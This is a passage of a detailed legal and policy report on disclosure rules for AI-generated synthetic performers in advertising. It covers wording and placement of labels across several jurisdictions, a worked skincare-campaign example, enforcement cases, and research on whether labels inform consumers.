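The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 allow a deployer to use a platform's labelling tool, but the deployer remains responsible for the disclosure. If a copied TikTok campaign loses its label, the national authority can pursue the agency or brand that decided to use AI. A notice in the video itself avoids most labelling failures because it survives editing, compression and copying unless someone crops it out.

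## Wording and placing the label, worked on one campaign

A notice inside the video stays with the file, but the advertiser still has to decide its wording, position and time on screen. New York's law requires only that the notice be conspicuous, while the EU's Code of Practice regulates even the proportions of the letters. A brand that advertises in several countries can meet most of the rules with one carefully worded label.

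### What the label must say

The New York State Senate's act requires an advertiser to disclose "that a synthetic performer is in such advertisement" but lets it choose the wording. Croke Fairchild's most cautious wording for clients follows the statute: "This advertisement contains one or more synthetic performers generated using artificial intelligence." The firm also suggests plainer versions such as "AI-generated performer", which more people would understand, and recommends using both where there is room. At the end of August 2026 it knew of no guidance from the state's attorney general, so none of these phrases is certain to be enough. "AI-generated" would also be inaccurate for a figure made with conventional animation, which New York's law may cover, while "computer-generated" is accurate for both kinds of figure.

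California's law, in the signed text that GovBuddy reproduces, requires wording "substantially similar" to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer ...". "Made with AI" probably falls short, because viewers could take it to mean the background or the music. "AI-generated performer" is more likely to qualify, but a brand has little to gain by testing it in court. An advertiser can use "no human performer is depicted" only if nobody real appears, so an ad that mixes a generated woman with filmed customers needs the "synthetic performer" wording.

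In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice must make the capital letters "AI" the main visual element of the label, unless a national language law requires the local abbreviation. The European Commission offers three free icons: a basic one with only the letters, one that adds "generated" for wholly synthetic content, and one that adds "modified" for material that AI has partly changed. If a generated woman holds a filmed jar, neither word fits neatly. The basic icon with a sentence beside it avoids the choice, although icons with words did better in the Commission's user tests. According to Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), using an official icon does not in itself establish compliance.

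South Korea's regulator, the KFTC, accepts short phrases. For blogs and other written posts, Lee & Ko's article for Chambers gives the examples "Includes virtual person" and "This post contains a virtual person generated by artificial intelligence (AI)". On photos and videos, "virtual person" is enough.

A large "AI" followed by "This performance features a synthetic performer" can serve as one label for New York, California and the EU. The South Korean version needs the Korean term for a virtual person, 가상인물. Britain's ASA prescribes no wording, so the same label would work there if the ad needs one. Croke Fairchild advise writing the notice in the language of the ad, which means translating the sentence for a Spanish-language campaign in New York.

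### Where it goes and how long it stays

Croke Fairchild treats the FTC's standard for clear and conspicuous disclosures as a practical benchmark for New York. The disclosure should be close to the content it explains, and its size, contrast and time on screen should let people notice and understand it. Fine print and hyperlinks don't qualify. Under the FTC's 2023 endorsement Guides, a disclosure should also use the same channel as the claim, so a spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure.

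California similarly requires a disclosure that is "difficult to miss" and easy to understand, and that a reasonable consumer is likely to "notice, read, and comprehend" in the ad's medium. The label does not have to be near the performer, so a strip along the bottom of the frame could comply if people would notice it.

South Korea has the strictest rule on where the label goes. Kim reports that it must appear near the virtual person for as long as that person is on screen. If the video cuts from a close-up to a wide shot, the editor may have to move the label. In a written post, the notice belongs in the title or at the start.

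The EU's Code is more detailed about timing. The label must be recognisable from the moment a person first sees the content, without a click or close attention. In a video it must appear at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption, such as a commercial break. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to show it throughout. Under the European Commission's guidelines, "first exposure" applies to each viewer separately, so someone who joins halfway through should also see a notice where possible. For a 15-second ad, the simplest solution is to keep the label on screen from the first frame to the last, which also suits South Korea's rules.

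The Code suggests placing the label in the top right corner, provided nothing covers it. An agency should recheck the placement after cropping a widescreen film for phones, since the crop can remove that corner and the platform's buttons can cover the label. The label must normally be part of the picture itself, although an overlay that appears to be on the picture is also acceptable. Where EU accessibility law applies, the label must also have strong contrast and be detectable by screen readers.

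Under the Code, an audio deepfake in a radio ad must open with a short spoken notice in plain words, either in the language of the ad or in English. Reminders must follow at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. If the listener has a screen, for example in a car, the label must appear there as well. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* (2026) lists a tone as one form the notice can take. However, a signatory may rely on a tone only if it also takes steps, such as a public information campaign, to teach people what the tone means, so a cream maker with one radio spot is better off using words.

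California's law covers audio ads, so the advertiser has to speak the notice in a radio spot, although "read" is an odd test for a spoken notice and "depicted" is an odd word for a voice. "This AI-generated performance features a synthetic performer" should satisfy both California and the EU, and it takes up about three seconds of a 30-second spot.

### Labels that fail

Most weak labels contain accurate words that the audience is unlikely to notice or understand:

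- A pale "AI" on a white bathroom wall fails because people can't easily see it. An official icon makes no difference if it has the same colours.
- A label that flashes for one second at the start of a video fails because many viewers won't have time to read it, and anyone who joins later sees nothing.
- "Images created with AI" in tiny footer text fails even if the footer belongs to the banner itself. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) considers this no better than a technical label that exists only in a website's source code.
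- A notice behind a menu, such as Meta's "About this ad" screen, fails in the EU because people have to look for it. In New York it has the same weakness as a notice behind a hyperlink.
- "Our virtual ambassador" or "digitally enhanced" fails because it could describe a real person. The Commission rejects the word "assistant" as a disclosure for chatbots for a similar reason.
- A spoken notice over a video with nothing on screen fails under the EU Code, which allows sound only as an addition to a visible label.
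- A spoken notice at the end of a radio spot fails in the EU because the listener has already heard the whole message.

Vogue's notice on the Guess advertisement appeared in tiny type in the top corner of one page. The position was sensible, but the notice would be a poor model now because New York requires conspicuous disclosure and a reader could easily miss this one.

### A skincare campaign under six sets of rules

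Suppose a brand plans to launch a moisturiser in January 2027. A sound trial has shown that the cream reduces dryness over four weeks, but the trial did not measure wrinkles. The brand tells its agency to use AI-generated people, so it knows what is synthetic and is a deployer in the EU. The agency delivers four items:

- In the video, a realistic AI-generated woman rubs the cream into her cheeks and smiles. She says nothing.
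- The picture shows the same woman's face "after four weeks", with lines that the agency has smoothed away using AI.
- In the radio spot, a natural-sounding synthetic voice that belongs to nobody says that the cream is for dry skin and names the shops that sell it.
- The last item shows an AI-generated woman in a white coat. A caption calls her a dermatologist, and she says that she recommends the cream to her patients.

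| | Woman using the cream | Improved skin | Radio voice | AI-made dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer law | No label unless her skin is used as proof | Unlawful with any label | No label | Unlawful with any label |
| New York | Label | Label required, but can't save it | No label | Label required, but can't save it |
| California | Label | Can't be saved; label duty for stills disputed | Spoken label | Label required, but can't save it |
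| EU | Label | Label required, but can't save it | Disputed; use a spoken label | Label required, but can't save it |
| South Korea | Disputed; use a label | Unlawful with any label | Disputed; a spoken label is safer | Banned |
| UK | Usually no label | Unlawful with any label | Usually no label | Unlawful with any label |

The video needs a label in New York, California and the EU because its subject looks like a real person, is not recognisable as any particular person and demonstrates the product in the foreground. The agency can't use the EU's lighter rule for creative works because the video shows the ordinary use of a product, much like the teleshopping film that the Commission excludes from that rule.

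Under American consumer law, whether the film needs a label depends on whether it presents the woman's generated skin as proof that the cream works. It does so if the camera stays on her cheeks and the caption invites viewers to see the difference. On the reasoning in the *Colgate* sandpaper case, the brand must then disclose that the skin is computer-generated, and it also needs evidence that the cream has this effect. If the film ends while she is still rubbing in the cream, it offers no such proof, and deception law gives no reason for a label. The ASA would probably reach a similar result in Britain.

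The dispute in South Korea is whether a synthetic woman who doesn't speak counts as recommending the product. The cautious course is to label her and leave out captions such as "my skin feels softer", because they describe an invented experience and would be false even with a label.

The improved picture is unlawful because it promises fewer lines, and the brand has no evidence for that. The ASA's guidance and Lee & Ko's article on South Korea both give a similar example of an unlawful ad. The dispute over whether California's law covers still images makes no difference here, since the picture would be false advertising there anyway. The brand should replace it with photographs of people from the trial and claim only what the trial measured.

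The rules differ most on the radio spot. New York's rule excludes audio advertisements, and the spot doesn't violate American consumer law if the voice plainly speaks for the company and the claim is true. California will require the notice from January 2027. The British test probably doesn't require one, since buyers learn nothing false about the cream.

The EU's position on the radio voice is less settled. Gleiss Lutz reads the Commission's guidelines to mean that even an anonymous voice can be a deepfake if it sounds real, whereas an obviously robotic one is not. The guidelines list a person's voice among the things a deepfake can imitate, and they treat the involvement of real people as part of authenticity. However, the Commission exempts synthetic voices for fictional characters when nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Most listeners would assume that a human was reading a shop's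 address, so a brand could argue only weakly that they don't care who reads it. The three-second spoken notice is therefore worth including.

South Korea's rules on label placement cover text, photos and video but give no format for sound. An announcer who reads the company's message may not count as a person recommending the cream. If the brand uses a spoken notice in South Korea, it should state in Korean that the voice is virtual.

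No label works for the computer-generated dermatologist, because she lacks the qualifications that the FTC's Guides require of an expert endorser, and has no patients and no opinion. A notice that she is computer-generated would contradict a caption that calls her a dermatologist. Gleiss Lutz likewise says of celebrities that an ad with a correct AI label can still be unfair in the EU if it leaves the impression of a genuine endorsement.

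Advice on this item can go out of date quickly, as it did in South Korea. The KFTC's April draft listed "virtual expert" among the acceptable labels, so a brand might have planned to use that label for its AI-made dermatologist. The Cosmetics Act's ban on AI-made experts now probably rules out the dermatologist, whatever the label. The brand could instead pay a real dermatologist who has studied the trial. It could also remove the white coat and the title and have a labelled presenter report the trial result in the third person.

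### What a missing label could cost

Suppose the brand makes 40 versions of the video, with different headlines and lengths, and runs them in New York without a label. At $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, the total depends on what a court counts as a violation:

- If the whole campaign is one violation, the brand owes $1,000.
- If each version is a violation, it owes $1,000 plus 39 times $5,000, or $196,000.
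- If each version runs in three outlets and each placement is a violation, there are 120 violations and it owes $1,000 plus 119 times $5,000, or $596,000.

Croke Fairchild mention that violations might also be counted by day. Forty versions running for 30 days would then make 1,200 violations and a penalty of $5,996,000, which seems far out of proportion to a missing line of text.

The statute gives some support to counting violations by version rather than by placement. An advertiser must make the disclosure when it "produces or creates an advertisement", in any "medium or media" where the ad appears. One ad can therefore appear in several media, which weakens the case for counting placements. It is still arguable whether a new headline makes a new advertisement. A brand could also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after an earlier one, so 40 versions released on the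 same morning would all be first violations, with penalties totaling $40,000.

In California, prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so 40 versions could cost up to $100,000 if each counts as one violation. If the dermatologist said that she used the cream herself, the FTC could treat her as a fake customer under its rule on testimonials, with penalties of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation, more than New York would charge for ten later violations.

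In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million, because the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover applies. For a small firm, the lower figure applies, so the maximum for one with a turnover of €40 million is 3%, or €1.2 million.

The small firm gets the lower ceiling only if it meets the EU's definition of small, which also covers staff numbers and ownership. A subsidiary of a large cosmetics group normally wouldn't qualify, whatever its own turnover. Unlike New York's penalty, these ceilings don't multiply with the number of versions, although an authority can treat a large campaign as a more serious breach. Gleiss Lutz adds that competitors and consumer organisations may go to court to stop an ad. Replacing 40 versions mid-launch may cost a small firm more than a modest fine.

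### Records and contracts

The brand needs a record for each version of each item. It should identify every synthetic person and voice, the tool that made them and the date they were made, because the Commission's guidelines exempt deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. It should also include a screenshot or recording of the label as the audience saw it in each outlet, since a file on the agency's server doesn't show what a platform cropped. The brand should keep the trial report with these records.

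For companies that sign the EU's Code, a general description of how they label, with real examples, can be enough. Those that regularly make deepfakes also need a process for checking the labels, where appropriate. Bird & Bird advise companies that don't sign to go through the Code's requirements and record why they depart from any of them and what they do instead. For the radio spot, a short note on why the brand did or did not treat the voice as a deepfake would be more useful to an authority than the full history of prompts.

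Croke Fairchild recommends a written check before any ad goes out, in which someone records whether the ad may contain a synthetic performer, whether an exclusion applies and whether the notice is in place. The firm suggests starting with ads that are already running, including product listings in online shops.

The contract between brand and agency should deal with the same facts. The terms that matter most for this campaign are:

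- The agency identifies every generated or altered person and voice when it delivers the work, including crowds and stock images.
- The contract names who adds the label to each version, and who checks it after translation, cropping and copying.
- The agency preserves Content Credentials and other marks in the files.
- Each side tells the other promptly about a complaint, a missing label or a change of tool.
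- The party responsible for a missing label pays for the consequences.

Shin & Kim also suggest writing South Korea's labeling duty into agency contracts and the guidelines that brands give influencers. For influencers, Croke Fairchild suggests adding training, approval before posting and the right to have faulty posts corrected. In the EU, the deployer should agree on similar terms with the companies that distribute the ad.

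A contract can't change who is liable to a regulator. In New York the brand probably has the duty to disclose, even if the agency has promised to add the notice. The brand can claim against the agency for breaking that promise, but a €60 million claim is worth very little against an agency with a turnover of €4 million.

In the EU, a brand that reserves the right to approve every use of AI probably becomes a deployer and shares the duty to label. A brand that cares about its reputation will usually want that control anyway.

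New York's disclosure duty depends on actual knowledge, so a brand that receives a delivery note listing "woman in bathroom: generated" can't claim it didn't know. But not asking the agency whether the woman was generated would help this campaign very little, because California doesn't require actual knowledge, the EU's definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on the deployer's intentions, and South Korean advertisers can owe damages without fault. A brand without records would also struggle to prove that a model in another ad is a real person.

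Accurate records can hurt a brand if nobody acts on them. Suppose the delivery notes correctly list the generated woman in all 40 versions, but three versions lose their labels when somebody duplicates the campaign. The brand may honestly believe that every label is in place. But on the most natural reading of New York's law, what matters is whether the brand knew that the ad contained a synthetic performer, and the notes prove that it did. Whoever keeps the notes should therefore have the authority to stop a version from going out, and should check the published ads as well as the files.

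## The enforcement record

A regulator can act against a synthetic advertisement because it makes a false claim or because it lacks a required label. Most of the known cases up to December 2026 concern false claims. The labelling laws are new, and a missing label is harder to prove than a false claim. Influencer advertising gives some idea of what may follow, because regulators have counted missing labels there for years.

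### New York's complaints

New York's attorney general was receiving complaints about unlabelled synthetic performers by September 2026, three months after the law took effect, according to Net Influencer. The office did not publish the number of complaints. Consumers cannot sue under the law, so a complaint has no legal effect unless the office acts on it.

On 17 November New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office, leads the unit and was still hiring for it. FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) that the office listed the synthetic performer law among the powers it can use against AI harms.

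Advertising labels are unlikely to be the unit's priority. Its main task is to enforce the RAISE Act, which from January 2027 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes the unit's other work on chatbots, scams and intimate images without mentioning advertising. The RAISE Act also carries much larger fines. A first violation can cost $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), while a first missing label costs $1,000.

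As of early December, the office appears not to have announced any case, settlement or guidance under the synthetic performer law. The first penalty may well come as an extra charge in a fraud case, where the office would be investigating the advertiser anyway.

### South Korea's fake doctor

South Korea has the best-documented case of an AI-made expert. On 10 June 2026 the food and drug ministry said it had referred a distributor and one of its division heads to prosecutors. The company sold processed foods made from ingredients such as vitamin C and yeast, and advertised that they lowered "body age" and reversed ageing. It used AI to generate a middle-aged doctor who was hard to tell from a real person and posted videos of him recommending the products on YouTube and other social media. According to 김 (2026), in *"노화 방지 효과 설명하더니, 정체는 AI 가짜의사"…81억 챙긴 업체 '덜미'*, the company sold about 650,000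 products for 8.1 billion won between September 2025 and May 2026.

The ministry's online monitoring team found the advertisements late in 2025, and the platforms blocked or deleted the videos that November at the ministry's request, but sales continued for another six months. The company also advertised through its own online shop, so it is unclear how much of the 8.1 billion won the doctor brought in.

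This was a false-claim case. The ministry charged the company under the food advertising law, which already prohibited advertisements in which doctors, pharmacists or professors recommend a food. The duty to label virtual persons took effect nine days before the announcement, and the videos had been offline for months by then.

The ministry's yearly totals of illegal online advertisements for food and medicines give a rough idea of its workload. Kim's figures average about 4,900 a month in 2023, 8,100 in 2024 and 7,700 in the first nine months of 2025. The large rise in 2024 could mean that sellers broke the law more often or that officials looked harder. The totals stop before the labelling rule began, so they can't show whether it has had any effect.

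When the government announced its labelling plan in December 2025, it also promised faster removals. Officials wanted to review suspect advertisements within 24 hours and block the most harmful ones before the review was complete. They also planned to make people who knowingly spread false information liable for up to five times the loss they cause. The speed of removal probably matters more to an online seller than the size of the penalty.

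The KFTC plans to check advertisements with virtual persons in 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 이용자 10명 중 7명 거래 과정서 불만·피해…공정위, 내년 가상인물 광고 점검*. By then, advertisers will have had at least seven months under the rule. The same article reports that seven in ten users of AI products and services had run into a problem or suffered harm. That survey covered the products people use, so it is weak evidence about advertisements with synthetic people.

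An ordinary KFTC case from 2026 suggests what a penalty might look like. In August the KFTC imposed a surcharge of 340 million won on the matchmaking company Duo, which had claimed without evidence to have the most members from the professions and top universities, and had falsely claimed to be the only such company with an external audit (장, 2026, *공정위, '거짓 광고' 듀오에 과징금 3.4억*). The surcharge was about 4% of what the fake doctor's employer took in during nine months.

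The other case is closer to a missing label. In July the KFTC sanctioned three plastic surgery clinics that had given patients discounts in return for writing reviews on apps, forums and the clinics' own websites, as 장 (2026) reported in *3개 성형외과의원의 표시광고법 위반 광고행위 제재*. As with an unlabeled synthetic video, the public lacked a fact about the speaker. But a discount will appear in a clinic's accounts, whereas a finished video may hold no trace of how it was made.

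### China

China has acted against both kinds of offence. In late 2025 the Chinese press reported what it called Beijing's first case of false advertising made with AI. A company had used AI to make Li Zimeng, a well-known newsreader on state television, appear to promote a fish oil product on its video channel. The advertisement claimed the product was a remedy for dizziness, headaches and numb hands and feet, although it was an ordinary food. The city's market regulator fined the company 200,000 yuan. Li's fame probably helped, since viewers could recognise her and anyone could ask whether she had made the film, which is not possible when an advertisement uses an invented doctor.

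China's Cyberspace Administration works on a much larger scale. In February 2026 it reportedly announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled synthetic content. Few of those accounts may have belonged to advertisers, but the campaign shows what a government can do when it can order platforms to search for unlabelled files, a power that New York's attorney general does not have.

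### The FTC and the review generator

The FTC's best-known action over AI-made testimonials was against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In September 2024 the agency accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive. One feature turned a few words into a product review with specific details the user had never supplied, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop selling the feature but paid no penalty. Two of the five commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside because it considered the complaint legally inadequate and the order a burden on AI innovation.

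The reversal helps companies that sell writing tools, but the 2024 rule on testimonials still applies to a brand that publishes an invented customer's words. In the same month, FTC staff sent letters to ten companies warning that they may have broken that rule. The letters carry no penalty, but they make it much harder for the recipients to deny knowledge later, which the rule requires for civil penalties.

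### Britain's uncounted complaints

ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* records "a growing number of complaints" about AI-generated advertising content but gives no figure. The ASA resolved over 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements that year, and a few dozen or several thousand of those could have been about AI. None of the rulings described earlier penalised an advertiser simply for leaving out a label.

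The ASA now depends less on complaints, which alone would miss most realistic synthetic people. In 2012 it spent 67% of its regulatory resources on complaints and 5% on its own monitoring and prevention. By the end of 2025 the shares were 38% and 45%, and its software scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements that year.

### The EU's first four months

The EU's duty to label deepfakes had been in force for four months at the start of December 2026. A fine requires an investigation, a hearing and a decision, which together rarely take less than four months, so having no fines by then would mean little.

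Each member state decides which authorities enforce the AI Act. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency and Denmark its Agency for Digital Government. Neither is mainly an advertising regulator, and their officials may have little experience of judging commercials. Governments had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed that deadline. The first orders over unlabelled advertisements may therefore come from courts, if a competitor or consumer organisation sues under unfair competition law.

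### Twenty years of hidden advertising, and four of counting

Influencers have to tell their followers when a brand pays for a post. This is the closest comparison for an AI label, because both require a short notice about something the audience can't see and the person posting may prefer to hide.

The ASA has measured compliance twice. In its 2021 study, 35% of influencers' advertisements on Instagram were properly labelled. For the second study, published in May 2025, it captured 50,000 pieces of content from 509 accounts on Instagram and TikTok, and staff checked a sample of the advertisements among them. About 57% complied, 9% had an unclear label and 34% had none. Missing labels were therefore a much bigger problem than unclear ones, accounting for about four in five failures.

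The ASA's monitoring may have caused some of the rise of 22 percentage points. After the first study, the ASA began naming repeat offenders on its website. But Instagram had also promised the Competition and Markets Authority in 2020 to make paid posts harder to disguise, and the second study included TikTok, where habits may differ. Without a comparable group of unmonitored influencers, the causes can't be separated.

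The European Commission and national consumer authorities published a similar check in February 2024. Of the 576 influencers they checked, 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it. The authorities marked 358 for further investigation. These results aren't directly comparable with the British ones because the Commission counted influencers, while the ASA counted advertisements. An influencer who labels nine out of ten advertisements would add nine compliant advertisements to the ASA's figure but fail the Commission's test.

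The most pessimistic evidence comes from Twitter. In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million posts about brands and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones lacked a disclosure. The share fell only slightly over the years, despite tighter enforcement by regulators. They had to infer which posts were paid for, so their figure is less certain than the ASA's, but their data include posts that no regulator had picked out.

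This record suggests that a disclosure rule can be in force for years while a third or more of the advertisements it covers lack a notice. Compliance with AI labeling rules could be higher, since large brands have lawyers and checklists while many influencers work alone. It could also be lower, since followers can often guess from a discount code or shop link that a post is paid for, whereas a good synthetic performer gives them no such clue.

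### Why missing labels are harder to punish

A regulator does not have to show how a film was made in a false-claim case, such as the one over the robot puppy, but in a missing-label case it must show that the person on screen is synthetic. This is difficult because the published file has often lost the marks that would identify it as synthetic, and detection software makes mistakes. The advertising agency's records are the most reliable evidence, but a regulator can demand them only once it has reason to suspect a particular advertisement.

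New York's attorney general must also prove actual knowledge, which is hard when a small shop has kept no records.

Disclosure rules are also hard to enforce against advertisers abroad. It is unsettled whether New York's law reaches them, and even if it does, a state official would struggle to collect $1,000 from a web shop with no American assets. South Korea could refer the fake doctor's employer to prosecutors because investigators could find the company, but the ASA addressed its ruling on Henry's Boots to unknown persons.

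The penalties also give regulators little reason to bring cases. The state's legal costs could easily exceed the penalty for a first violation, unless a court counts each version of an advertisement separately. The first well-funded defendant may also challenge the law itself. Croke Fairchild regard it as a natural candidate for a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, especially since the legislature never defined "conspicuous". The act has a severability clause, so a court could strike down one provision and keep the rest. A careful attorney general would probably choose a first case with plainly deceptive facts, which again makes a fraud case more likely than one over the silent model with the bottle.

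### Sellers who will never label

The most harmful synthetic advertisements come from people who would never obey a labelling rule. New York Attorney General James's office has warned about investment scams promoted with AI-made impersonations of celebrities. Yonkers Times' *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms* describes how such a fraud usually ends. When the victim asks for the money back, the scammers demand fees first, then find new excuses after each payment. They disappear once the victim stops paying. One sample advertisement in the alert promised profit with a "ChatGPT bot". The office thought that social media sites might be hosting billions of scam advertisements a day.

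New York's labelling law does not cover versions of this fraud that imitate a celebrity, because a recognisable person is not a synthetic performer. It does cover an invented financial adviser, but a $1,000 penalty will hardly deter a thief who already risks prison. Removing the advertisements quickly, tracing the payments and making platforms check who is buying the space would help more.

Much of the purpose of labelling laws is to govern businesses that intend to obey, so it would be unfair to judge the laws by how many scams they stop. But governments invite that judgement when they justify the laws by pointing to fake doctors, as South Korea did. Freund, the advertising lawyer, expects breaches of the FTC's existing disclosure rules to increase simply because generating content is becoming cheaper and faster. Breaches of labelling laws are likely to increase for the same reason.

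### What a low count can show

A year without a case is very weak evidence of how many advertisers comply. Suppose that advertisers run 10,000 unlabelled advertisements with synthetic performers in New York in a year, one in 1,000 draws a complaint, and one complaint in 20 leads to a case. The expected number of cases is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is about 61%. With only 1,000 unlabelled advertisements, the expected number is 0.05, and the chance of seeing none is about 95%. These rates are invented, but any plausible ones lead to the same conclusion.

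A low count means that the risk of a penalty has been small so far. That risk can rise quickly once a new unit finishes hiring, and the office can still bring a case over an advertisement that stopped running months ago. A low count also does not prove defiance of the law. David Donovan, who heads the New York State Broadcasters Association, told the Associated Press in June that local stations were ready to comply, although the law does not hold them liable for the advertisements they carry.

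Measuring compliance requires checking a sample of advertisements, whether or not anyone has complained. The ASA did this for alcohol in early 2025, when it collected nearly 6,000 paid advertisements, screened them with a language model and had staff review the ones it flagged. About 96% appeared to follow the rules, but this overall figure hid a much worse result for alcohol-free drinks. Of the advertisements for those drinks, 48% raised possible problems, and many did not clearly state the drink's strength, which the rules require.

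The same method would need to change for synthetic performers. A reviewer can see that a beer advertisement omits the alcohol strength, but can't see whether a model is a real person. An authority would have to pick advertisements at random and ask each brand who the people in them are. Brands with accurate delivery notes could answer in a day, and the share that could not answer would also be worth publishing.

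## Do labels inform consumers?

Even if every advertiser obeyed the labelling rules, consumers might learn little from the labels. People have to notice a label and understand it to be informed. The label should also help them judge the product or claim more accurately, without misleading them about unlabelled advertisements. Researchers have tested all four, but rarely together, and more often with news pictures than with advertisements.

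### Retouched photographs

Governments required labels on altered advertising pictures long before generative AI. Since 2013 Israel has required a notice covering at least 7% of any advertisement in which editing has made a model look thinner. Since October 2017 France has required the label "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures in which software has made a model's body thinner or fuller. Breaking the French rule carries a fine of €37,500, or up to 30% of spending on the advertisement. Since July 2022 Norway has required a standard mark on pictures in which an advertiser or paid influencer has changed a body's shape, size or skin.

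The main aim of these laws was to stop people, especially young women, from comparing themselves with bodies that don't exist. In *Disclaimer labels on fashion magazine advertisements*, Marika Tiggemann and colleagues (2013) tested whether notices help, first with 120 women students and then with another 114. The women saw fashion advertisements with no notice, a general notice that the pictures were digitally altered, or a notice naming the altered parts of the body. Neither notice made the women less dissatisfied with their own bodies, and the detailed notice increased dissatisfaction among those who often compare their looks with other people's.

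When Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers pooled the research on disclosure labels in 2020, they found that the labels did not protect viewers' body image. *Directing gaze* (Bury, Tiggemann and Slater, 2014), an eye-tracking study of 60 women, suggests why. The women looked at the labels, but a label that named a body part drew their eyes to it.

These experiments took minutes, so they can't show what years of labelling do to a population. No study seems to have compared body image in France before and after the law. The law did affect what some companies supplied. On the day it took effect, the picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting commercial photographs edited to reshape a model's body.

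The purpose of an AI label is easier to achieve than that of a retouching notice, because the label only has to inform people how a picture was made. But the retouching experiments show that people can read a notice, believe it and still react to the picture much as they would have without it.

### Noticing the label

People often overlook labels on paid content. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) had 242 people read an online news story that an advertiser had paid for, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. They then tracked the eyes of 60 readers and found that 90% looked at a notice in the middle of the story, compared with 60% for one at the bottom and 40% for one at the top.

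The most useful test of AI labels in video advertisements comes from MediaScience, an advertising research company, which showed advertisements to 900 people in the United States. Marketing Dive reported the results in 2026:

| Label | Realised the ad was AI-generated | Liked the ad | Positive about the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Icon for the whole ad | 38% | 56% | 44% |
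| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text for the whole ad | 49% | 69% | 49% |

Even with continuous text, the most effective label, half the viewers were unaware. More than a third of viewers were aware without any label, so the text informed only about one in five of those who would otherwise have been unaware.

If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and a gap of less than ten points between two groups could easily be chance. So only the continuous text clearly did better than no label, though the text in the first three seconds came close to doing so. The icon made no detectable difference, which is a problem for the EU's Code of Practice and its "AI" icon. Viewers preferred icons to the other formats by 13 percentage points, perhaps because icons are easy to ignore. Duane Varan, who runs MediaScience,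 thinks people could learn what an icon means, but that advertisers need to use text at first.

The Institute for Health Policy and Leadership's *SB 1146 Promoting Transparency in AI-Generated Health Advertising* (2026) describes a California bill, separate from SB 1050, on health advertisements that show AI-made figures as doctors or other health care providers. The bill would require an easily readable notice for the full length of a video.

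In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) report three laboratory eye-tracking experiments in which AI labels attracted early glances and drew viewers' attention away from the persuasive content. Advertisers will dislike that, but consumers have to notice a label to learn anything from it.

California's industry coalition has warned that people will learn to ignore notices if they are everywhere, but nobody seems to have tested this. Most of these experiments took place in a single sitting, so participants had no time to get used to the labels. On current evidence, continuous text is only just noticeable enough, and an icon alone is not.

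### What people think "AI-generated" means

People who do notice an AI label generally understand it to mean that a computer made the picture. In two online experiments with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people believe humans had been less involved, whether or not AI had made the image. So people also believe wrong labels, such as those that platforms' detection software sometimes puts on genuine photographs.

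A label's wording affects what people infer from it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on pictures, reviews earlier research in which participants correctly connected "AI generated" with AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The AI Act uses the term "deepfake", but on a label it would suggest that an honest advertiser meant to mislead people.

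The label "AI-generated" has a milder version of the same problem, because people tend to read it as "made without human involvement". In 2024 Altay and Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines labelled as AI-generated seemed less accurate, even when they were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed no human had supervised the writing. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People have had two more years to get used to AI since then, but newer work on advertisements points the same way. Kerim and colleagues compared "human made", "AI assisted" and "AI generated", and found that stronger wording worsened people's attitudes more and made the advertisement seem less authentic.

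MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on a small interview study from Linnaeus University in Sweden, which found that 18- to 30-year-olds trusted video advertisements "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called cheap and lazy. The article recommends the softer wording to brands as safer.

That advice is risky for consumers. Almost every AI-made advertisement involves human supervision, including the Guess pictures, so the phrase would be true of an advertisement with an invented model but wouldn't tell consumers that the model doesn't exist. "Edited with AI" is accurate when an editor has replaced the wall behind a real actor, but it misleads when the editor has replaced the actor. California's model wording avoids this problem because it names the performer.

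In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues showed 105 people AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. Participants found the more detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail did not change how they engaged with the images.

Researchers know much less about whether viewers can tell which part of an advertisement a label refers to. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media feeds, notes that there is little research on how to connect a disclosure to the areas of a picture that AI has altered. Someone who sees "AI" on an advertisement with a generated woman and a filmed jar may wrongly doubt that the jar is real. The first version of California's bill, set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analysis, would have required a disclosure long and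 clear enough for viewers to understand "that the performer is not a real human being". This is a good standard for research too, but most researchers only ask participants whether they think AI was involved.

### Judging the claim

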